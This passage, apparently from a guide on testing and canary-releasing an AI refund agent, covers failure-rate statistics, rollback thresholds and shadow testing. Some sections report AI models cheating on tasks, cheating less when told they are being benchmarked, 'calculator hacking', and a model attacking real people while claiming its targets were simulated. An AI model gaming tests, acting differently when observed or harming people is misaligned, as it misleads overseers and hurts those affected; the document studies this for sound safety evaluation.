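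Another approach is to make failures more common, then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it produced harmful answers more often. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model was 100 times as likely to write a particular answer, that answer counted for one hundredth. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities around 0.01% from 500 samples.

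The same paper shows how many failures a single run can miss, even with ordinary sampling. Llama-3.1-8B was one of five small models tested on 313 harmful requests. When it answered each request once, always choosing the likeliest next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

Wording mattered even more. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million. With the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, it rose to 19%. This is another reason for the refund team to vary its forbidden requests instead of repeating them.

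The refund team may not be able to use importance sampling. It requires access to the model's weights, which providers of commercial models do not usually give. Angell and colleagues tested it on single answers from models that do not reason before answering, whereas an agent's run also includes tool results and a customer's replies.

### Forecasting from near-failures

A clean test can also hide how close each task came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this information to predict failures in larger deployments. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour. They took the ten highest probabilities, put them on a doubly logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the number of queries. By extending the line, they could use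 1,000 test queries, for example, to predict the highest probability among 100,000.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a release look safer than it is.

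A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but the true failure rate could be 1% when the forecast is 0.1%. The forecasts also assume that live queries resemble the test queries. Most of the experiments used the probability that a model assigned to a specific harmful text, which can be calculated without observing a failure. The refund team has only five runs of each task, all clean, so its estimated probabilities are all zero and it can't fit a line to them. It would first have to run the riskiest tasks hundreds of times.

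### Evidence from earlier versions

The team may have evidence about the agent's failure rate before the test begins. In a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every rate as equally likely, 200 clean runs give an upper limit of 1.5%, the same as before. If earlier versions also completed 1,000 clean runs of similar tasks, counting those runs in full lowers the limit to 0.25%. If the team counts each earlier run as a tenth of a run because the candidate uses a new model, the limit is 1.0%. The choice of discount matters more than the test result, so the team should set it before the test and explain it.

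Even without prior evidence, the estimate depends on the choice of prior. After 200 clean runs, assuming that all failure rates are equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.5%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" choice, gives 0.25%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to neutral priors because they can give conflicting advice, and prefers using all the available information. It also warns that upper bounds meant to be conservative can give misleading results in later calculations. If the baseline has 1,000 clean runs and the candidate has 200, comparing upper bounds makes the candidate look five times as risky, although neither has failed.

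*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that adding upper bounds together compounds their pessimism. If the candidate's 200 runs contained no unauthorised refunds, leaked addresses or deleted records, the upper bound on the rate of each is 1.5%. The bound on their combined rate is also 1.5%, because no run contained any of the three, whereas adding the separate bounds would overstate it as 4.5%.

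In 1993 Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also found that models of how software improves as engineers fix its faults could not avoid the need for excessive testing. Aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this limit would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years.

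Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, disagrees in part, arguing that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every one. They disagree less than their titles suggest, because testing can be enough to support a modest target even when it can't support an extreme one. A retailer that can accept a 1% failure rate needs 299 independent clean runs. If it needs a rate of one in a million, it has to rely on something other than testing, such as a payment service that rejects refunds above a fixed amount.

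### When test runs differ from live use

All these calculations apply only to runs like the ones the team tested. Kaur points out that a clean test places no upper limit on the live failure rate without some assumption linking test prompts to live ones. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Real attacks may look more like the benchmark prompts, but Kaur had no large public collection of attacks to check this.

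The agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The team can look for signs of suspicion in the agent's written reasoning, but this check may become less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not by itself show which way the results are wrong. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. Telling the model in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If recognising a test reduced unauthorised refunds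 by the same factor of about five, a bound of 1.5% in the test would be compatible with a live rate of about 7%.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar live situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The line given to Fable 5.2 also revealed something about the test's purpose, which may be why it had such a large effect.

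A failure in a test still counts, even if the agent believed the situation was simulated. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The refund team should likewise count a forbidden refund as a failure even if the agent wrote that the customer was probably fake.

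Replaying real conversations can make a test more representative and harder for the model to recognise as a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had held with earlier OpenAI models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. The candidates showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as models in live use did. The study also compared the replays with OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts, using kinds of misbehaviour that had such prompts and whose live rate changed by at least half between releases. The replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

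The predicted rates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and live environments, especially in how tools responded. The refund agent depends on an order database and a payment service, so its team would have to reproduce both as they were at the time of each conversation. A 21-fold error would outweigh the benefit of increasing the test from 200 clean runs to 2,995, which lowers the upper bound on the failure rate by a factor of 15.

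## How many failures to require before blocking or rolling back

Suppose the refund team now sends 5% of live traffic, or 1,000 conversations a day, to its candidate. This share is the canary, and the traffic that stays on the baseline at the same time is the control. On the first day, the candidate sends a customer a confirmation email with the wrong order number, a mistake the baseline makes about once in 2,000 conversations. The team has to decide whether one such email justifies rolling back, which means returning all traffic to the baseline.

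### Why ratios mislead when failures are rare

At the baseline's usual rate, a canary that handles 1,000 conversations a day should average half a wrong email a day. One wrong email in a day is therefore twice the usual rate, so a rule that acts at twice the usual rate acts on the first failure. If the team instead compares the canary with a control that has no failures, one failure in the canary is an infinite increase.

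Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes a service that receives 10 requests an hour and aims for 99.9% success. One failed request makes the hourly error rate 10%, which is 100 times the permitted rate (the chapter gives this as 1,000), and uses up 13.9% of the failures allowed for the month. In *Canary Analysis Service*, Davidovič and Beyer (2018) report that the relative comparisons in Google's system, which checks hundreds of thousands of changes a day, work "extremely poorly" when a measure is typically zero.

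With a failure-count minimum, even an infinite ratio cannot trigger a rollback on its own.

### What a higher minimum gains and loses

If failures are rare and independent, the number in a fixed period follows the Poisson distribution. When the team expects λ failures, the probability of at least three is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

If the candidate is no worse than the baseline, λ for wrong emails is 0.5 a day. The table shows each rule's chance of triggering within the day.

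| Rule | No change (0.5 expected) | Threefold rise (1.5) | Tenfold rise (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on one | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| Act on two | 9% | 44% | 96% |
| Act on three | 1.4% | 19% | 88% |

Rolling back after a single failure would reject a sound candidate on two days out of five, often enough for people to start ignoring the alarms. Davidovič and Beyer describe incidents in which users ignored a failed canary and released a broken version, and they trace many of these to mistrust of the automation. Requiring three failures nearly eliminates false alarms and still catches most tenfold rises in the failure rate, but it misses four out of five threefold rises.

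The smaller, threefold rise is easier to catch over more conversations. Over 10,000 conversations, an unchanged agent would send five wrong emails on average. Requiring at least 11 before acting gives a 1.4% chance of a false alarm and an 88% chance of catching a threefold rise. A minimum of three would be too low, because an unchanged agent would reach it 88% of the time. The rule therefore has to state both the number of failures and the number of conversations, as in "three in 1,000 conversations". Under that rule, the team can act as soon as the third failure arrives without adding false alarms, because the count can't fall. Restarting the count every day does add false alarms.

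Requiring a minimum number of failures can also reduce false blocks in the test suite. For the 40 regression tasks that each succeed 99% of the time, requiring two failures instead of one cuts false blocks from one in three to 6%. But this rule would pass a candidate that always fails one task and passes the rest. A better rule is to run every task three times and block the release if any task fails at least twice. This blocks a sound candidate 1.2% of the time and always catches a task that has stopped working. Unlike rerunning only the failures, it gives every task three runs, even if it passes the first.

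### Comparing the canary with the control

The Poisson calculation needs a known baseline rate. If the team doesn't have one, or if the rate changes with the season, it can compare the canary with the control instead. Lindon and Malek (2020) describe how to do this in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*. If the versions are equally good, the chance that the next failure occurs in the canary equals the canary's share of traffic. Given the total number of failures, the canary's count therefore follows a binomial distribution with that share as its probability. The failure rate doesn't have to be constant, because a busy evening may double the failures but does so in both groups. Lindon and Malek also give a version that remains valid under repeated checking.

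If the candidate and the control fail at the same rate and get equal traffic, the chance that all of five failures come from the candidate is (1/2)^5, or 3.1%. For four failures it is 6.3%, so five is the smallest number that can reach a one-sided 5% level. If the candidate is a canary with 5% of traffic, the chance that both of two failures come from it is 0.05², or 0.25%. For a single failure, the chance is exactly 5%.

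| Failures in the control | Candidate failures needed, equal traffic | Candidate failures needed, 5% canary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 13 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 3 |

The minimum is lower for the small canary because its control has handled 19 times as many conversations. If the baseline produced failures at any noticeable rate, some should have appeared in the control. The evidence against the canary weakens quickly once the control has failures too. With three failures in the canary and 20 in the control, the canary's failure rate is 2.9 times the control's, but the p-value is about 0.10. A fourth canary failure would bring it below 0.05.

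A small canary produces too few failures for a lower minimum to make it more sensitive. If the candidate sends wrong emails at three times the baseline's rate, a day of equally split traffic would typically produce 15 from the candidate and 5 from the baseline, a statistically significant difference. With a 5% canary, the same day would typically produce one or two from the candidate and nine or ten from the baseline, which is not significant. However, the equal split exposes ten times as many customers to the worse version.

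The size of the control group also affects the chance of detecting a rare failure. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the makers of a widely used release tool, advises comparing the canary with an equally large group of baseline servers started at the same time. This removes differences, such as caches that have not yet filled, that can distort measures of speed. But it also leaves out most of the control data. After a tenfold rise in wrong emails, a one-day comparison reaches significance about 42% of the time with a control of 1,000 conversations and about 87% of the time with all 19,000. The refund team could use the small control for response times and the full one for failure counts.

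Both comparisons require a random split of conversations. If the canary receives only simple orders, its 5% of conversations may contain only 1% of the opportunities for failure, and the binomial calculation will make the candidate look safer than it is.

### The harm accepted while waiting

With a minimum of three failures, at least three customers will receive a wrong email before the team rolls back. If wrong emails occur at ten times the usual rate, the first arrives after 200 conversations on average and the third after 600. At three times the usual rate, the third arrives after 2,000 conversations on average, or two days of the canary.

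Suppose ten of 100 candidates have the tenfold fault. In one day, "act on one" rolls back about 35 of the 90 sound candidates, and "act on three" rolls back about one. But under "act on three", each faulty candidate that is caught sends two more wrong emails first, roughly 18 in all, and about one faulty candidate that "act on one" would have caught is missed. That candidate will send 100 wrong emails a day if the team then releases it to everybody. The missed candidate causes more harm than the waiting, which is a good reason to increase traffic in steps.

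That is probably acceptable in exchange for avoiding 34 needless rollbacks if the failures are wrong order numbers, but it would not be acceptable if each failure disclosed a customer's address.

A small canary also limits the harm while people respond. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version that fails 20% of requests raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point when it receives 5% of traffic. If the refund team takes two hours to confirm the third wrong email and roll back, the canary will send about 0.4 more wrong emails, compared with eight at full traffic.

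### Setting minimums by severity

The minimum should depend on whether the team can undo the harm. An engineer can correct an order number, but nobody can make a stranger forget an address. The refund team might write the following rules, using assumed baseline rates:

| Event | Act on | Minimum exposure before a low count supports release | False alarms | Catches a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
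| Unauthorised refund or leaked address | 1 confirmed | 299 conversations in which it could occur | none, if the event is real | not applicable |
| Refund smaller than the customer is owed (1 in 10,000) | 2 | 3,000 conversations | 3.7% | 80% |
| Wrong order number in an email (1 in 2,000) | 3 | 1,000 conversations | 1.4% | 88% |
| Needless transfer to staff (1 in 50) | 30 | 1,000 conversations | 2.2% | almost always |

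The team must reach the minimum exposure before proceeding, but not before rolling back. If two customers are underpaid in the first 100 conversations, the team rolls back at once. But 100 conversations without an underpayment don't justify proceeding, because even a candidate that underpays customers at ten times the usual rate would have a 90% chance of producing none. The 299 conversations in the first row come from the clean-run calculation for a 1% failure rate.

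Drug regulators make a similar exception for single events. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for Industry* on drug safety, one well-documented case can be a warning signal, particularly if the event is extremely rare without the drug or if it returns when the patient takes the drug again.

The refund team can copy the second test by replaying the failed conversation with the payment service disconnected. If the candidate repeats the mistake in six of ten replays and the baseline never makes it in ten, the one-sided p-value is 0.005. The team then knows that the candidate handles that conversation worse, even after only one live failure. The replays do not measure how many live conversations resemble the failed one.

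The team can also change the product so that a single failure does less damage. Google suggests retries and fallback paths for services with little traffic. Retrying a refund could pay the customer twice, but the payment service could hold the candidate's refunds for an hour so that staff can cancel a wrong one. An underpayment or a wrong payee would then be easier to correct, and the team could wait for a second or third case of the milder errors before rolling back.

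### Deciding what counts as one failure

The Poisson figures assume that failures are independent. If the email service breaks for five minutes and three customers receive wrong messages, the team has three reports of one incident. If every incident affected three conversations, the expected half a failure a day would mean one incident every six days. Each incident would trigger the "act on three" rule, raising the daily false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 15%.

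The team should therefore merge reports that share an outside trigger, such as an outage or one customer who opened four conversations about the same order. It should not merge failures just because they share a fault in the candidate. If a badly worded prompt causes three unrelated customers to receive the wrong order number, the rule should count three failures. The rule needs to define an incident before the canary starts, because a developer could otherwise explain away almost any cluster of failures as "one bug".

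When monitoring misses failures, the same minimum is harder to reach. If monitoring catches half of the wrong emails, a tenfold rise produces 2.5 recorded failures a day instead of five, and the "act on three" rule detects the rise 46% of the time instead of 88%. Lowering the minimum to two raises detection to 71%, with false alarms at 2.6%. Comparing the candidate with the control is still fair if monitoring misses the same share of failures in both groups, but it does not recover the missed failures. The shares may differ if a language model does the grading and the candidate phrases its messages differently.

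The team learns of some failures only when a customer complains. If 30% of complaints arrive by the end of the first day, a tenfold rise in these failures looks like a threefold one, and the "act on three" rule catches it 19% of the time. Comparing the candidate's first day with a full month of baseline complaints would make the candidate look better than it is, so the team should compare conversations of the same age in both groups. Where possible, it should also use a faster measure, such as a script that checks every email against the order database.

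### Settings in canary tools

Release tools also have minimums, but these usually count measurements rather than failures. Kayenta, Spinnaker's canary analysis tool, needs at least 50 data points per metric in each run, and Spinnaker's guidance is to start with three one-hour runs. At one reading a minute, a one-hour run collects 60 data points, but the refund canary would handle only about 42 conversations in that time and produce an expected 0.02 wrong emails. The run could therefore meet the minimum while providing almost no information about the failure.

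According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, the default judge normally uses the ratio of the canary's average to the baseline's. If either average is zero, the ratio is undefined, so the judge skips its limit on the size of the change and relies on a significance test at 98% confidence. For error counts, Spinnaker instead recommends measuring the share of paired readings in which the canary's value is higher.

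According to Spinnaker's *Configure a canary*, the canary judge by default removes empty readings and does not require a measure to have data. A team can set it to treat empty readings as zeros, which makes sense if the system logs only errors. But if the error log breaks in both groups, the judge compares two identical series of zeros and passes the measure.

Argo Rollouts, another release tool, lets a team set how many errors make a measurement fail and how many failed measurements end the rollout. The second limit is zero by default, so one failed measurement ends the rollout. In an example from Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, a measurement fails at ten or more errors in five minutes, and the analysis fails after three such measurements, which takes at least 30 errors. The refund canary handles only three or four conversations in five minutes, so this rule could never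 end the rollout. In another example, a measurement fails if the success rate is below 95%. With three or four conversations per measurement, one failed conversation puts the success rate below 95%, so failures in three separate intervals would end the rollout.

Flagger's *How it works* describes a similar setting for the number of failed checks that triggers a rollback. The example sets this number to ten, checks every minute that at least 99% of requests succeed, and raises the canary's share of traffic by five percentage points at a time to 50%. If every check passes, reaching 50% takes about ten minutes, and the refund candidate would handle about 40 conversations in that time. These examples suit web services with thousands of requests a minute. Before copying them for an agent, a team should work out how many failed conversations each setting would allow and how many conversations the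 candidate would handle in total.

When traffic is low, Google also suggests combining related services or generating artificial requests. The refund team could do the first by counting all errors involving money together. Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures among real users, so the team should count real and artificial requests separately.

### The drug-safety rule of three reports

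Drug regulators have long dealt with rare events, unreliable reporting and ratios based on very few cases. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) applies one such ratio to the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected side effects. The ratio divides the share of one drug's reports that mention a reaction by the share of all drugs' reports that mention it. If 4% of a drug's reports mention liver damage and 1% of all reports do, the ratio is 4.

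They required a signal to have at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which is slightly stricter than the usual 5% significance level. The three-case minimum prevents a single report of an unusual reaction from counting as a signal just because its ratio is enormous. The refund team could combine its criteria in the same way. Three wrong emails in the canary against 20 in the control would meet the first two conditions but fail a 5% significance test.

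The convention is still in use. A study listed by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also requires three reports and a 95% interval for the ratio that lies above 1. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which examines antibiotics in a Japanese database, keeps all three 2001 thresholds and adds a correction for multiple tests.

Evans and colleagues found 481 signals of possible side effects for 15 newly marketed drugs. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the patient's illness, and 17% (about 82) needed further evaluation. In drug safety, three reports are enough to start an investigation but not to withdraw a medicine. A canary rollback is much easier to reverse than a drug withdrawal, so a team can reasonably roll back on evidence that would only lead a drug regulator to investigate.

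## Choosing the size and length of each canary stage

Google defines a canary rollout as evaluating a change on part of a service for a limited time. This limits how many customers a bad release can reach before the team notices. The share of all requests that fail because of the change is its failure rate multiplied by the canary's share of traffic. In Google's example, a change that fails 20% of the time in a canary with 5% of traffic affects 1% of all requests. For the refund agent, the same failure rate would spoil 4,000 conversations a day after a full release and 200 a day in a 5% canary.

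The number of customers a fault harms depends as much on how long the canary runs as on its share of conversations. A 5% canary that runs for 20 days before anyone spots the fault harms as many customers as one day of full release. Google also points out that its calculation covers only availability, not incidents such as a data leak. If the refund agent sent its whole customer list to a stranger, limiting the canary to 1% of conversations would make little difference.

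### What to assign to the candidate

The team first has to choose whether to randomly assign single requests, conversations, users or whole customer accounts to each version. If it assigns single requests, the candidate might promise a refund that the baseline refuses in the next message. The comparison is also less reliable, because one version's reply can change what the other has to deal with next. Assigning whole conversations avoids this, but a customer who comes back the next day about the same order may get the other version.

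Assigning by user solves that problem too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this when they tested a new version of Airbnb's customer-support assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*. A company that sells its agent to other businesses may have to assign whole customer accounts instead, because colleagues in one business often work on the same records.

Larger units provide fewer independent results. If the refund agent's customers average two conversations each during a stage, and results from the same customer have a correlation of 0.3, then 2,000 conversations carry about as much information as 1,540 independent ones. If the unit is a whole business, a canary may contain only a few dozen accounts, so the team has the same small-sample problem it had with its test suite. Larger units also concentrate the harm, because the same person encounters the fault repeatedly.

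The refund team should probably assign by customer, because a return often takes more than one conversation. It should also keep the same customers in the canary as the share grows, so that nobody switches back and forth between versions.

### Why a percentage is not a sample size

Published advice usually gives the first stage as a percentage. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* suggests 1% or less for a few hours to a day, to look for crashes, error spikes and slow responses. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Brazilian bank Nubank started each variant of a card-delivery agent at 1%. AWS recommends 5–10% for a new version of an agent, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends the same share for 24 to 48 hours.

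Under that last recommendation, the refund candidate would handle between 1,000 and 4,000 conversations, while an internal help agent with 50 conversations a day would handle between two and ten. Spotify can learn something from a 1% canary because its example canary contains 10,000 users.

The table shows a possible plan for the refund agent. It assumes the baseline succeeds in 80% of conversations and the team compares the candidate with all the traffic that remains on the baseline during the same stage. The last two columns concern a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

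| Stage | Candidate's conversations | Smallest detectable drop in success rate | Chance of seeing the fault at least once | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for one day | 200 | about 8 points | 18% | 0.2 |
| 5% for two days | 2,000 | about 2.6 points | 86% | 2 |
| 25% for two days | 10,000 | about 1.3 points | nearly 100% | 10 |

The first stage can detect only serious breakage. A candidate with the 1-in-1,000 fault would get through it without a failure 82% of the time, so a clean first day justifies little more than starting the second stage. About 12 customers would suffer the fault over all three stages, compared with 20 every day after a full release.

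Even the third stage would miss a one-point drop in the success rate about 42% of the time, and after a full release such a drop would mean 200 fewer successful conversations a day. The stages may also be too small to test how the agent handles rare safety events. If one customer in 50 presses for a forbidden refund, the three stages together contain about 244 such conversations, but the team needs 299 without a failure to support a failure rate below 1%.

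The Airbnb test shows the same limits in practice. At the 5% stage, 1,346 users had the new assistant and 1,328 had the old one. The share of users who solved their problem without a human agent was 5.1 points higher with the new version, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12. With an interval that wide, the smallest detectable change is about 10 points. When the test had grown to about 139,000 sessions in each group, the gain was about 1.8 points. The 5% stage was still large enough to show a big change in behaviour, a drop from 9.56% to 2.49% in the share of replies that offered to connect the user to a person.

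For the internal agent with 50 conversations a day, the three-stage plan would produce about 30 candidate conversations in total. Even with half of all traffic, the candidate would need 80 days to reach 2,000. After a month of an even split, the team could detect a drop of about 6 points and would have a 53% chance of having seen the 1-in-1,000 fault. Sending less than half the traffic to the candidate makes little sense at this volume. Having someone read all 25 of the candidate's conversations each day would be more useful, because it can expose faults that a comparison of success rates would miss.

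### How long a stage should last

The release schedule limits how long a canary can run. Google notes that a team releasing daily cannot run a canary for a week, and strongly advises against running several canaries at once because their effects can mix. The refund plan takes five days, so the team can make about one release a week.

The minimum length of a stage depends on the work. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs overnight may miss them. For systems that process long jobs, Google recommends a canary that lasts at least as long as one unit of work. For example, if a customer mails back a jacket on Thursday and expects the refund the following week, a two-day stage would end before the agent had finished the case. The team can start the next stage on schedule if it keeps following the earlier customers, but it shouldn't count their unfinished cases as successes.

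A two-day stage may also fall on a weekend. The control runs at the same time, so the comparison remains fair, but a candidate that handles Saturday's simple questions well may do worse with Monday's disputes. The 25% stage in the table would be more informative if it lasted a full week.

### Who should meet the candidate first

A canary release usually goes to staff first, then volunteers, then low-risk customers, then everyone. Staff can report faults precisely, and the retailer can easily correct their orders, but they know the returns policy and seldom press for a refund it forbids. Volunteers are more forgiving than other customers, and low-risk customers, such as those with only small orders, may never raise the most difficult cases. Each group needs a control drawn from the same group, and good results in one group don't guarantee good results in the next.

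Airbnb expanded its new assistant by region and language. During the experiment, an older bot handled German, Japanese and five other languages, so the measured gains apply to conversations in English, Spanish and French.

The team can also restrict what the candidate may do. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists limits on an agent's tools, number of calls, data access and use of money or computing time. The refund candidate might begin by looking up orders and drafting refunds, then issue refunds of up to 20, and finally issue refunds up to the full limit of 100. Each new permission needs its own minimum number of conversations, because a clean stage without the refund tool provides no evidence about how the candidate uses it.

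Lonkar also requires the candidate to stay unchanged during the canary. If a developer edits the prompt on the third day, the team has a new candidate, and the first two days of results belong to the old one.

### LinkedIn's case for moving quickly to an even split

LinkedIn found that its teams increased traffic slowly and learned little from the delay. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reports that the company ran over 5,000 experiments a year, and that an average experiment went through four stages of about six days each. Teams spent 6 days at 5% of traffic and 6.5 days at 50%, as if the two stages had the same purpose. In 2015 they used more than 300 different sequences of percentages.

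In Xu and colleagues' approach, the early stages limit harm and a later stage at 50% of traffic measures the effect. If a share q of traffic goes to the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is smallest when q is one half. At 5%, the variance is 5.3 times as large as at 50%. After the 50% stage, a team can add a short stage to check that its servers can handle more traffic, or keep a small group on the old version for a month or more to study long-term effects.

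They describe three common mistakes:

- *Waiting at a small share for statistical significance.* In a company poll, most people thought that two weeks at 5% was more likely to produce a significant result than one week at 10%. LinkedIn's data showed the opposite.
- *Assuming that a small share always costs less.* If a change loses 1% of revenue, two weeks at 10% costs more than two days at 50%. In their example, only the shorter and larger test is able to detect the loss.
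- *Going from 10% straight to 100% because the site has millions of users.* Some 60% of experiments affected fewer than a tenth of active users, and measures such as revenue vary too much for a small sample.

The first mistake matters less for the refund agent. Extra weeks add little at LinkedIn, probably because many of the same people return to the site. Customers with a refund problem return less often, so two weeks at 5% and one week at 10% would be about equally precise, and the larger share would mainly save a week. The argument for an even split still holds, because a week at 50% would reduce the smallest detectable drop to about 0.6 points, less than half the figure for the 25% stage.

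LinkedIn automated the early stages. Its software estimates risk by multiplying three quantities: the relative change in a metric, the share of users the release affects and the share of traffic in the next stage. It then picks the largest traffic share, up to 50%, that keeps the risk below a limit set by the metric's owner. Its statistical test allows daily checks.

Xu and colleagues replayed this method on 484 past experiments, using data collected at 50% of traffic to simulate the smaller stages. At 5%, it would have advanced 58% of the experiments after one day, and a full week of data would have led to the same recommendation every time. Across all the early stages, it would have stopped 29% of the experiments, and the rest would have reached 50% in a median of 12 days, about half the actual time.

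### When one failure can be expensive

LinkedIn's settings allow up to a 20% chance of advancing an experiment that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of stopping one that is safe. Xu and colleagues are comfortable with this because the company can identify bad experiments quickly. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, the experiment advances.

LinkedIn's default is reasonable when a fault slightly lowers a measure until somebody switches it off. It is less reasonable for an agent that moves money, because one faulty action in a bank can cause large losses, as Gupta and colleagues warn. Seven days at 1% would give the refund candidate 1,400 conversations, in which a fault that occurs once in 10,000 has only a 13% chance of appearing. If the fault did not appear, the candidate would advance under LinkedIn's default, even though the team had learned almost nothing about that fault.

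LinkedIn's formula includes a partial safeguard that sets minimum values for both the share of users affected and the share of traffic, so a severe effect counts as risky even when few people encounter it. But the formula measures risk as a change in an average, which one wrong payment in 1,400 conversations hardly affects.

The refund team can therefore use LinkedIn's schedule for the success rate and keep its fixed rule for unauthorised refunds. It can also cap the loss. With a limit of 100 per refund and one refund per conversation, the most it can lose is 20,000 in the first stage and 1,000,000 in the third. If the payment service also stops the candidate once it has paid out 1,000 in a day without human approval, those figures fall to 1,000 and 2,000.

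Nubank also makes its action tools idempotent, which means that repeating a call has no further effect. Models sometimes retry a call after an unclear result, and an idempotent refund tool would not pay the customer twice.

### Testing on real conversations before any customer is exposed

In a shadow test, the candidate receives a copy of live traffic and the system records its output, but customers see only the baseline's replies. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests this for high-risk uses, before a limited rollout with stopping criteria fixed in advance. If the refund team shadowed all its traffic for one day, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would appear about 20 times without harming anyone.

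Shadow testing is straightforward for software that only produces text, but harder for an agent because its actions change the world. Google warns that artificial traffic sent to a billing system could charge real customers, and a shadow refund agent connected to the live payment service would pay real refunds. If the team disconnects the service, the candidate gets no refund result on which to base its next step. The candidate also can't rely on the customer's next message, because the customer is replying to the baseline. If the baseline asked for an order number and the candidate asked for a photograph, the customer's reply answers only the request for an order number.

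GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated agent workflows, describes two separate checks that help with the first problem. A preview shows which changes the agent would make, and a "shadow evaluation" makes them on a safe copy. The refund team could first compare the candidate's proposed refunds with the policy, then send them to a test version of the payment service to check that the calls work.

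Simulated tools can answer the candidate's calls when no such copy exists. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) describes 281 simulated tools based on a company's production catalogue. The researchers avoided the live versions partly because an agent might change real customer data.

Williams and colleagues faced the same dilemma when they used new OpenAI models to replay past coding-agent conversations. They could seldom restore every outside system to its earlier state, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. So they used another language model to simulate the tools. It could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only versions of network services.

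To check how realistic the result was, they had a model pick the real continuation from pairs of one real and one simulated. Without the extra information, it picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it picked the simulation 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The test used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff worked with a coding agent. A simulation that looks real to a model may still give the wrong failure rate. The team can check this by replaying the baseline on its own past conversations, because any difference between the replayed and recorded failure rates then comes mostly from the simulation.

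For ordinary chat, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, based on about 1.3 million conversations. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Some errors were far larger, such as the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it would miss a refund agent that gives in after the customer's fourth appeal.

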